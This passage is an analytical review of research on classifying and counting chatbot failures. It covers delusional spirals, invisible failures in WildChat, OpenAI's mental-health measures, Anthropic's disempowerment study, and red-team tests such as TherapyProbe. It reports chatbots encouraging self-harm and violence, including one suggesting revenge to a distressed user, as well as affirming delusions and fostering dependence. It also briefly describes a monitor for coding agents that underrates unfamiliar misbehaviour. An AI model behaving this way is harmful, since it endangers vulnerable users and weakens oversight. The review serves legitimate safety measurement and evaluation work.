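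Two members of the team read every user message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. Since they read only marked messages, 69 is a minimum for these logs. The chatbot acknowledged the user's pain after 66% of the suicidal messages and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56%. After 9.9%, or about seven, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. After violent messages it discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. (One passage in the paper puts encouragement at 17%, but this is probably the figure for discouragement in the wrong place, since the introduction also says a third.)

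The team did not check the chatbot's replies individually in the same way, and the codes for assisting harm failed seven times out of ten, so the true shares could be well below 9.9% and 33.3%. Such replies did occur, though, and an operator needs only one confirmed exchange to justify a failure class. In one, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her at his side.

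### Patterns without prevalence

These percentages come from a selected sample, so they don't measure how common spirals are among people who use chatbots. Everyone in the sample had reported harm or had a family member who did, and the team dropped logs in which it saw no sign of delusion. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the average user's messages, but that figure depends on how the team chose its users. To estimate prevalence, researchers would have to draw users at random from everyone on a service.

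The sample also can't show that a code is a warning sign, because it contains no unharmed users to compare with. If chatbots also claim to have feelings in nine out of ten long, happy companion chats, finding the claim in 18 of 19 harmful ones would barely help a reviewer identify harm. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their inventory describes what happened to their participants and can't be used to distinguish delusional logs from others.

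A few users account for much of the material in the 19 logs. One user wrote or received 31% of all the messages, so the team averages most of its rates over users. Only three users had five or more suicidal messages, and only two had five or more violent ones. Among the chats with a recorded model, 81% were with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so some of the patterns may be specific to that model.

Collecting known cases is still a good way to find classes for a rare harm. A random sample of the same number of messages would have shown how ordinary people use chatbots, but it might not have included any delusional spirals. Doctors often learn of a new side effect from a handful of patients, long before anyone knows how many others have it. The sequence of messages in each log is also useful because it can help researchers decide what to look for just before and after a crisis.

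### WildChat and the eight archetypes

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) instead sampled everyday use from WildChat, a public dataset of 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT, running mainly on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof kept the English-language conversations, removed some kinds, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest. They have a commercial interest in the subject because both work at Bigspin AI. TWiT's *can your ai be failing silently expert explains hidden risks*, a write-up of a podcast with Potts, describes the company's business as analyzing conversations between people and AI.

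The researchers explored the data separately, and then each reviewed a sample of 100 transcripts by hand, using provisional labels from a language model as a guide. They used this reading to derive eight "archetypes" of invisible failure, which are failures the user does not visibly react to. A conversation can fit more than one archetype.

| Archetype | Definition |
|---|---|
| The confidence trap | The AI gives wrong information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it |
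| The silent mismatch | The answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody objects |
| The drift | The conversation loses its connection with the user's original goal |
| The death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the AI keeps giving much the same answer |
| The contradiction unravel | The AI contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging the change |
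| The walkaway | The user stops writing with the goal unresolved and no complaint |
| The partial recovery | Someone notices an error and corrects course, but the goal is only partly met |
| The mystery failure | The goal is not met and no other archetype explains why |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 labelled all 100,000 conversations and found at least one failure in 62,557, or 63%. It classed 79% of these as invisible, 12% as visible and 9% as mixed, where the user objected to one problem and missed another. Potts and Sudhof conclude that an operator who relies on complaints and corrections would catch only 12% of failures. Including the mixed conversations, which also contain a reaction, raises the figure to 21%. The most frequent archetypes were the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap, in that order. Only ten conversations were mystery failures.

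The 79% is high in large part because most of the conversations are short. In 63% of them (by coincidence the same percentage as the failures), the user wrote only once. A user who never writes again can't complain in the log, so a failure in such a conversation is almost always invisible. In conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share of failures drops to 50%. That figure is more relevant to an operator whose users hold longer conversations, and it is still high enough to make complaints a poor way of finding failures.

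### Failures of usefulness and failures of safety

Few of the 62,557 failures are likely to be safety failures, because most of the answers could not plausibly harm anyone. The most common subjects in the sample include creative writing, interface design, software, translation and gaming. The silent mismatch is especially associated with creative writing, where a user who wanted a wistful poem might get a sad one.

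The archetypes don't separate the two, because they describe how a conversation goes wrong, not what could happen next. The false reassurance about the second blood-pressure tablet and a wrong release date for a film are both confidence traps. An operator could still use the class by adding a harm label, then sending confidence traps about medicines to a pharmacist and taking no action on those about films. The class would at least direct reviewers to conversations that look successful, where the Parkinson's team found its unnoticed drug errors.

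Potts and Sudhof removed conversations that WildChat's own labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, as well as those that consisted of an immediate refusal. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but they matter more for safety than for usefulness. The removed conversations included attempts to manipulate the chatbot, so no archetype could be based on such attempts, and the robustness class in the Parkinson's study has no counterpart here. Nor could an archetype be based on conversations in which a frightened user received only a refusal.

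Walkaways are hard to identify because the main evidence is that the user stopped writing. The definition requires an unresolved goal and an inadequate last answer, but it also counts the absence of a signal as the signal. People stop writing when they give up, but also when they have what they need or have something else to do. If the woman with the double dose stopped after the chatbot's reply, the log would be identical whether she had gone to bed reassured, phoned a pharmacist or fainted. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the same transcripts and agreed on whether a walkaway had occurred in only 49% of them, with a kappa of 0.16.

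### Agreement from a shared summary

Across all the archetypes, the two models had a kappa of 0.52 when they worked from transcripts. This low agreement was one reason Potts and Sudhof split the work into two stages. In the first, three models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each read the transcript and tagged it turn by turn with small observations called signals. Fifty signals concern the AI, such as a factual error or an unasked clarifying question, and thirteen concern the user, such as frustration or an abandoned thread. In the second stage, the labelling model assigned the archetypes without seeing the transcript, using a short report that listed the signals and noted where the three models had agreed.

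On a test set of 10,000 conversations, agreement between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rose sharply.

| Kappa between the two models | From the transcript | From the signal report | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and how the conversation failed | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| All archetypes together | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| The confidence trap | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| The walkaway | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
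| The drift | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The rise in agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two models that read the same report are more likely to agree, but if the report is wrong, they can agree on the wrong label. The models still disagreed when they tagged AI signals, with an average kappa of 0.47 (0.49 for "factual error" and 0.46 for "false confidence"). The confidence trap depends on both of those signals, yet its kappa reached 0.92 once the two models read the same report. Agreement fell again when Potts and Sudhof gave the models the transcript alongside the report.

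Pooling three models' labels can cancel out mistakes that only one of them makes. Potts and Sudhof also argue that the occasional wrong label does little damage because they are looking for broad patterns. That holds for random errors, but an error that the models share, such as treating silence as failure too readily, would distort the totals, and agreement between two models can't reveal it. Comparing the final labels with human judgement could, but Potts and Sudhof report no such comparison. They point out that checking one transcript may take long research, for instance into difficult code. Still, checking a few hundred transcripts on subjects that the checkers know well would be manageable, and Moore and colleagues show how informative 560 messages can be.

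### Testing the archetypes on newer models

A taxonomy built on chatbots from 2023 and 2024 may describe faults that developers have since fixed. To test this, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 WildChat conversations with a single user message and sent those messages to two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1). They call the result Future-2K. Under the same labelling procedure, the failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models.

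Part of this fall may come from the labelling. The paper says its procedure can reliably detect failures in the old answers because the labelling model is much more capable than the models it examines. The labelling model lacks this advantage in Future-2K, where Opus 4.6 graded its own answers and those of its peers, and a model that misses a mistake while writing may well miss it while grading. Most of the improvement is probably real, though, because GPT-4.1, which is older than Opus 4.6 and did none of the labelling, also has a rate under 10%.

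Potts and Sudhof also conclude that the great majority of failures remain invisible and that the archetypes keep much the same distribution. Future-2K only weakly supports either claim, because no user ever saw the new answers. A person who wrote to ChatGPT in 2023 couldn't accept, reject or walk away from an answer Claude Opus wrote in 2026, so a walkaway in this dataset is a label for behaviour that never happened, and invisibility has no clear meaning either. They acknowledge that four archetypes (the drift, the death spiral, the contradiction unravel and the partial recovery) are unlikely or unable to appear in a single turn. With those nearly ruled out, the same three archetypes were bound to be the most common again.

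The signals are more useful here because many of them concern the answer alone. Drifting off topic fell from 74 cases in the original answers to none in Sonnet 4.6's. Answering without asking a needed clarifying question fell from 39.5% of conversations to 21.7%. This second change is the most interesting for safety, because the double-dose case began with the same omission and it remained common in the newer model. But it is also among the signals on which the labelling models agreed least, with a kappa of 0.21.

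### Later use of the archetypes

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used the archetypes again on 26,958 conversations from an extended version of WildChat, about 1,000 per month from May 2023 to July 2025. The distribution of archetypes resembled the earlier one. They also examined how failures varied with the user's skill, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated from the transcript.

In the new sample, Potts and Sudhof found 4,335 conversations that were variations on one viral prompt for writing instructions to Midjourney, an image generator. The answers often seem not to have matched what the user asked for. These conversations all date from before October 2024 and make up about a quarter of those sampled from that period. The 100,000 conversations behind the archetypes come from the same months, and that study's exclusions did not cover such prompts, so its data probably contain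 thousands of near-copies of one exchange. A share of all failures in WildChat may therefore partly reflect how popular one prompt was. A second cluster of 1,654 conversations apparently came from an automated agent in chats for the online game Blockman Go. Potts and Sudhof removed both clusters for their main results on fluency.

In the remaining conversations, the most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled, but only 22% of the skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 86% for the least skilled. Together, these figures imply an invisible failure in about 14% of the most skilled users' conversations and 21% of the least skilled users', a smaller gap than in either comparison. Some of that gap follows from the definitions, because the model rated users as skilled partly for questioning and refining the answers, and a failure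 counts as visible when the user objects to it. The same behaviour therefore raises both a user's skill rating and the share of their failures counted as visible.

Conversations that contain complaints come disproportionately from people who question what a chatbot tells them. An operator who starts a review from complaints will therefore learn most about the failures those people encounter, and least about the failures that affect users who believe a wrong answer and act on it.

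## Fixing the classes in advance and counting them in live traffic

Researchers who build classes from transcripts can include only the failures they notice there, and some dangerous conversations look cheerful. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who enthusiastically tells ChatGPT they can drive 24 hours a day because they realised they were invincible after two nights without sleep. The chatbot may respond as if this were play and encourage it. The user doesn't complain, and a reader without clinical training might miss the problem. A psychiatrist would suspect mania, and could have defined a class for it before reading any transcripts.

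Clinical knowledge is one reason to fix the classes first. Another is that operators want to know whether failures are becoming rarer. If a team adds classes as it reads, the total may be higher in June than in May only because the team had more classes in June. Predefined classes can also tie each label to a norm that outsiders can look up and dispute, whereas inductive coding often leaves the norm unstated. For example, under OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, models should respect users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

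### OpenAI's guides to sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains counts of this kind for ChatGPT. The company calls its classes "taxonomies", though they are closer to marking guides. Each describes how to recognise a type of sensitive conversation, the ideal reply and the undesired ones. The guide to emotional reliance, for instance, separates healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. If a user says they prefer talking to AI, OpenAI wants a friendly answer that encourages contact with real people.

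OpenAI's staff work in five steps. They map the types of possible harm, measure them with tests, real conversations and user research, and ask outside mental-health and safety experts to review the definitions. They then retrain the model or change the product, and measure again and adjust. Fixing the classes "in advance" here means fixing them before the count. The staff may well have seen many logs by then, since the second step draws on real conversations.

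The guides cover three areas: psychosis and mania (including milder signs such as isolated delusions), suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI did not make depression a separate area because it thought its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. The table compares the GPT-5 version released on August 15, 2025, with the October 3 update.

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies in live traffic | Score on a hard test, August and October versions |
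|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 50%, then 97% |

The shares of users and messages describe what users wrote, so they count safety-relevant events and would be the same even if ChatGPT had answered all of these people perfectly. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplies the 0.15% for suicide by 900 million weekly users and gets 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI published the 900 million figure in early 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the result is right only if the share had not changed since October.

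The definitions differ even within one row. The 0.15% covers users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users fall into more than one area, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

The falls in undesired replies are harder to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rate. A 65% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also counts any reply that does not fully comply with the guide as undesired, which presumably includes minor lapses of tone as well as dangerous advice. The figures are decent evidence that the October version followed the guides better, but they don't measure how many people received a harmful answer before or after.

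All these estimates are fragile because the cases are rare. Suppose a screen marks 150 of 100,000 users as suicidal, but wrongly marks one in every 2,000 harmless users. About 50 of the 150 are false alarms, so the users it marked correctly make up about 0.10% of all users, not 0.15%. If it wrongly marked only one harmless user in 10,000, there would be about ten false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can change its figures considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. It does not say how many false alarms it had or how many real cases it found.

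### Why 92% is not a rate in live traffic

The jump from 27% to 92% in the table is easy to misread. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models did not yet answer ideally, so the August version was almost bound to do badly. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which supplements OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, gives what appear to be the same scores as 0.273 and 0.926.

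In a hypothetical example, a chatbot handles 10,000 sensitive conversations and answers 100 of them badly. To make a hard test, its developers combine 70 of the bad cases with 30 that it handled well. The chatbot scores 30% on this test, although it handled 99% of the original conversations well. A new version that fixes 60 of those 70 bad cases scores 90%. Nobody could work out from these two scores how often either version fails in use.

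OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how large the gap can be between failure rates on hard prompts and in ordinary use. On hard prompts about harassment, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's policy in 17.8% of cases. On conversations representative of ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy, a rate more than 300 times lower. Neither figure accounts for the filters that would stop some of these replies from reaching users.

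To get the lower figure, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the result automatically. This replay method is useful because it estimates live rates before release. But when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 Thinking on its own conversations, the results did not match what that model had done in live use, and the company acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The method also can't show whether GPT-5.5 tends to lead users into trouble over many messages, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies.

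Tests can show a decline that does not appear in live traffic. OpenAI reported in *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, an updated model for ChatGPT, scored 0.901 on simulated conversations about self-harm, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The drop was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or the online trial may have missed a real deterioration because self-harm comes up so rarely in ordinary traffic.

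OpenAI staff use the same guides to train the model and to grade it, so a high score shows that the model learned the guides, which may be wrong. OpenAI therefore also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the October version than from GPT-4o, an older model, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

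That comparison differs from what OpenAI's other figures would suggest. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would bring the total to about 74%, but the clinicians found a 39% reduction for mental health. The clinicians were judging deliberately hard conversations, so the figures do not necessarily conflict. A percentage reduction applies only to the set of conversations it was measured on, so it is unsafe to multiply reductions from different sets.

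### What happens to a count when the definition changes

The best argument for predefined classes is that they make counts comparable over time, but this works only if the definitions stay the same. Suppose an operator counts only users who state a plan for suicide and finds 100 in January. In July its clinicians reasonably decide to count hints too, and the operator finds 180. The operator can't tell from these two counts whether the number of people in danger rose, fell or stayed the same.

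OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change materially as it refined its guides, and that later measurements might not be comparable. In August 2026 it broadened the warning, saying that readers should not usually compare scores from earlier system cards with its latest ones because the policies, graders and test data had changed. The mental-health score in the August 2026 card is 0.981, against 0.926 in October 2025. It would be a mistake to report this as progress, because the earlier score comes from a collection of hard cases and the later one from conversations with simulated users. OpenAI also graded all the model's messages in those conversations, instead of only the last reply.

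When a test changes, developers can compare scores by running the old model on the new test, as OpenAI does when it puts several models in one table. To compare counts of real events, an operator has to label a sample of old conversations under both definitions. If January's log contains 100 cases under the old definition and 180 under the new one, then a July count of 180 under the new definition represents no change. Relabelling is cheap when an LLM judge does it, but it requires the old log, and many operators delete logs to protect their users' privacy. Keeping a small sample with users' consent would probably be worth the effort.

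Some revisions to the guide are worth making even though they break the series. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards become less reliable in long exchanges, so ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent and a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) extended this concern to risk that emerges across separate conversations. For example, on Monday a user may show signs of wanting to hurt someone, and on Thursday the same user may ask a question that would sound innocent from anyone else. Under a guide that treats each conversation separately, Thursday's conversation would not be put in any class.

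OpenAI's answer is the "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier warning signs. A model trained for the task writes the note, the system keeps it for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only where there is a serious safety concern. So far the notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's internal tests of challenging cases with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, they improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI again does not give the starting rates.

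The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note would carry over into a person's later conversations and could leave both them and a reviewer reading the transcript unsure why the chatbot had become so cautious.

### Defining disempowerment

Any psychiatrist would recognise OpenAI's areas. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to count a much less familiar harm, the loss of a person's hold on their own beliefs, values and choices. The study uses conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

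Under their definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife against her own values. Or she might know the facts and her own values, but let the chatbot write her public comment, which expresses a position she does not hold.

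Nobody can tell a person's true values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measure disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation makes the harm possible. They compare it to a visit to a doctor. The doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands about her illness, and so could disempower her, though a good doctor doesn't. Disempowerment is *actualised* when the user adopts a false belief or acts against their own values. Each of the three forms of potential has four levels, from none to severe, and the upper two are described below.

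| Form of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The chatbot confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks for moral verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the chatbot |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

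The grades in the first row depend mostly on what the chatbot did, while those in the other two depend mostly on what the user did. An operator could therefore improve its chatbot's answers and see little change in the severe cases in the second and third rows, at least until users changed their habits.

Sharma and colleagues also rate four amplifying factors that may make disempowerment more likely. These are authority projection (treating the chatbot as a superior), attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability (such as a mental-health crisis or isolation). Potential and actualised harm both became more frequent as these factors grew more severe, which suggests that a reviewer with limited time should start with conversations that contain them.

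### Counting in 1.5 million conversations

The study randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, and analysed them with Clio, an Anthropic tool that lets researchers study conversations in bulk without reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with almost no bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each one against the written definitions and described the relevant behaviour. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a language model summarised each cluster without quoting anyone. The researchers saw the ratings and the summaries.

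To validate Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations, giving 350 labels across the three forms and four factors. Opus matched the label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a rater who always chose "mild" would do so in all but the severe cases. Some of the study's main results count moderate and severe cases together, so confusing mild with moderate changes those totals.

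To check the screening step, the team ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Haiku discarded 12% of the conversations in which Opus found something moderate or severe. It discarded 78% of all the rated conversations, compared with 93% in the main sample, so the mix of conversations was different and the 12% may not hold there.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe levels of the other two forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

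Which class is most common depends on the severity cut-off. Reality distortion is the most common form at the severe level, but the clusters that include moderate cases drew on 7,200 conversations for reality distortion and 13,172 for action distortion. Rates also differ by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some form appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate could therefore fall just because a larger share of conversations were about software.

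### Potential harm, actual harm and the thumbs-up

The separate check for actualised harm looked for signs in the conversation itself, such as regret or actions taken on a false premise. It found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%. In one cluster of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the chatbot drafted, often to partners or relatives, and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Users in another cluster had come to believe in conspiracies or surveillance, and most still did. Some had ended relationships or lost money.

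Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as likely lower bounds, because people who regret something seldom come back to tell the chatbot, and people with a false belief don't know that it is false. That is plausible, but the rates are lower bounds only if the classifier also raises few false alarms, and the team adjusted it on only a handful of real examples. The team found no actualised value judgment distortion in the main sample. This may be due more to the method than to the users, since someone whose values have shifted would rarely announce it in the same conversation.

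Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three forms. Conversations with actualised reality distortion were also rated above average, but those with actualised action distortion were rated much lower, presumably because its signs include regret. *MonitrLLM* found that user dissatisfaction can help a reviewer find requests the chatbot misread, but it would lead the reviewer away from conversations where the chatbot tells people they are right. The evidence is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

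Sharma and colleagues also used these ratings to study change over time. Claude.ai keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so the team could apply one set of definitions to conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe potential increased over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The definitions stayed the same, so they can't explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

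### Companies that measure their own products

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the definitions, ran the classifiers and published the results for their own chatbots. OpenAI has an interest in low numbers, since a California court was coordinating several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health in early 2026. In Anthropic's study, a Claude model graded conversations with Claude models, which raises the same doubt about leniency as Potts and Sudhof's Future-2K. The figures may still be right, and some are unflattering to the companies, but outsiders can't check them without the conversations. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* includes a similar complaint, that nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its alerts to parents fail to go out.

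Sharma and colleagues published their full definitions and prompts, so another company could run the same count on its own logs. Until one does, comparisons between companies will be misleading. The Anthropic clusters for moderate or severe attachment drew on 4,150 conversations, about 0.28% of the sample, while OpenAI found heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of weekly users. These figures don't show that people are more attached to Claude, because Anthropic counted conversations, OpenAI counted users, and the two companies defined attachment differently.

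### Finding what nobody defined

A search that uses predefined classes finds only the kinds of failure someone thought to define. The woman who took her blood-pressure tablet twice fits none of OpenAI's three areas, because she isn't psychotic, suicidal or attached to the chatbot. Her conversation would not appear in any row of the table, even if the counting were perfectly accurate.

Defenders of fixed classes can reply that reviewers may discover new patterns inside a class. Sharma and colleagues defined authority projection as users placing the chatbot above themselves. When they clustered the 539 conversations with moderate or severe signs of it, they found a sizeable group in which users did the reverse and required the chatbot to call them "Master". Nobody had been looking for this pattern, and a plain count would have hidden it among the others. The classes came partly from clustering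 rated conversations before the team settled on its definitions.

This reply is limited because clustering works only on conversations that have already passed the screen and received a label. The "Master" group was included because it resembled what the classifier was looking for. A failure that resembled nothing in the definitions would have been among the 93% that Haiku discarded.

OpenAI has measured this problem in a different setting, where a language model monitors coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) inside the company and grades their misbehaviour from 0 to 4. To imitate an unknown type of misbehaviour, the researchers removed one known category at a time from the monitor's instructions and graded the same cases again. The monitor still placed 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. It usually detected the misbehaviour but underestimated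 its severity. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they would have missed most of these. The company is now developing extra stages to pick out unusual cases from levels 1 and 2.

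## Building the classes from simulated users, benchmarks and red-team tests

Every failure counted in live traffic has already reached a user. In the Parkinson's study, one user wrote about suicide and received no crisis contacts. Before launch, testers can send the same message in two hundred different wordings instead of waiting months for a second case. They can also change one detail of a conversation and hold the rest fixed, which is impossible with logs, and other laboratories can repeat the test. Schmidgall and colleagues had psychiatrists play the patients for their psychiatric-interview chatbot, partly to avoid exposing real patients to an unproven system.

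Testers also know what their simulated users are hiding. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has put his bills on automatic payment and written down his passwords, and the chatbot replies cheerfully. A reviewer who finds this in a log can't tell whether he is getting organized or preparing to die, but a tester who invented him knows and can judge whether the reply was a failure.

For failures that are both rare and serious, there is a stronger case for testing than for either of the other methods. But testers still need classes of failure, and they usually choose them before the first test conversation.

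### Lists of hazards and the prompts that fill them

AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, has twelve hazard categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health, law and money.

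Writers then fill the categories with prompts. For suicide and self-harm, they might write a direct request for a method, then the same request framed as fiction, and vary the wording until the category has enough prompts for a stable score. In a trial version from April 2024, MLCommons generated prompts by inserting phrases about a hazard into template sentences. Automated graders mark each reply as acceptable or not.

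This makes systems easy to compare, but it applies predefined classes in a new setting, and running the test doesn't add any new ones. The classes are also so broad that the woman who took her blood-pressure tablet twice would be put under "specialised advice" with somebody who got bad advice about a will.

Schmidgall and colleagues wrote a narrower list of risks for clinical conversations. They merged five existing safety frameworks and refined the list through a Delphi process, in which experts rate a draft item by item over several rounds. The clinicians, sixteen in the first round and thirteen in the second, came from fields including psychiatry, emergency medicine and surgery. At least 80% of the panel supported each of the final 21 risks, and average support was 96%.

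| Domain | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acute presentation | 2 | The patient plays down an emergency |
| Clinical history and medication safety | 4 | The patient invents symptoms for gain |
| Diagnostic reasoning and scope | 4 | The patient presses for agreement with a self-diagnosis |
| Mental health and vulnerability | 4 | The patient conceals a crisis |
| System exploitation | 4 | The user claims a false authority |
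| Autonomy and safety-netting | 3 | The patient decides without the facts |

Most of these are things that users do, such as hiding a crisis, so the list mainly sorts situations in which a chatbot is likely to fail, rather than the failures themselves. The team used this list and a second Delphi list of 18 relational skills to write 256 scenarios, each with an opening complaint, hidden facts, tactics for putting pressure on the chatbot and a scoring checklist. They then counted only three classes of failure: recommending a treatment that is unsafe for the patient, missing a warning sign, and sending someone in acute danger to care that isn't urgent enough. Even after special training, their chatbot made the third error in 33 of the 256 scenarios, most notably when the patient hid the crisis behind ordinary physical complaints.

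The experts largely agreed that each item belonged on the list, but the list may still be incomplete, since all thirteen could have overlooked the same thing.

### Searching for conversations that go wrong

In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) looked for failures that take a dozen turns to develop, which a single-prompt test would miss. They drew six categories from research on broken trust between therapists and clients, research on the harms of psychotherapy, and reported chatbot incidents.

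| Category | What the chatbot does | Severity weight | Failing conversations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis escalation failure | Misses signs of a growing crisis, especially hints | 1.0 | 15 |
| Validation spiral | Keeps affirming hopeless thoughts without offering another view or a way to cope | 0.8 | 19 |
| Boundary erosion | Encourages unsuitable intimacy or dependence | 0.6 | 9 |
| Harmful guidance | Gives specific medical advice or suggests dangerous ways of coping | 0.6 | 6 |
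| Empathy fatigue | Starts warmly and becomes mechanical | 0.4 | 12 |
| Alliance rupture | Wears down trust through small slights | 0.4 | 6 |

Each of the 12 patient personas combines a condition such as depression, a style of attachment to other people, and an attitude to being helped. A language model plays the patient and keeps running scores for distress, trust and willingness to disclose. A dismissive reply from the chatbot raises distress and lowers trust, so the patient's next message depends on how the chatbot has behaved.

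At each turn, the simulated patient chooses one of six moves, such as seeking validation, testing a boundary or revealing a crisis. The possible conversations form a tree, far too large to explore in full, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search. In its standard form, this method picks the move with the highest value of

$$\bar r_j + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the average reward after move $j$ (here, the severity of the failures found), $n_j$ is how often the program has tried that move, $N$ is the number of tries from that point, and $c$ sets how much weight to give to neglected moves. The first term sends the search back to conversations that went badly, and the second keeps it from settling on one of them too soon.

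Chandra and colleagues ran six of the personas against three small open-source mental-health chatbots. Each chatbot had given crisis resources for 85% to 92% of 50 direct statements about suicide, but all three missed crises that the patient disclosed indirectly over several turns. In one validation spiral, the patient said that everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot called the feeling understandable. Seven turns later, it told the patient that their exhaustion was valid. Each reply sounds kind on its own, which is why Morrin objects to tests that grade only the last message.

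As with OpenAI's hard tests, these counts aren't failure rates. With the same computing budget, choosing moves at random found 29 failing conversations, while tree search found 67. The proportions between categories are also doubtful, because the search earned larger rewards for some categories than for others.

Human raters agreed well on the categories, with a kappa of 0.73 on 150 conversation segments. (The paper gives the number of raters as three in one sentence and two in the next.) But Chandra and colleagues chose the segments to cover every category at several levels of severity, and kappa could be lower on a random sample, as it was for Moore and colleagues' codes. Three practitioners also reviewed 12 transcripts, and for ten of them they agreed on whether there was a concern. All 12 came from the detector's list of failures, so the review didn't measure how often practitioners would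 object to a harmless conversation.

### Sorting 51,693 harmful replies

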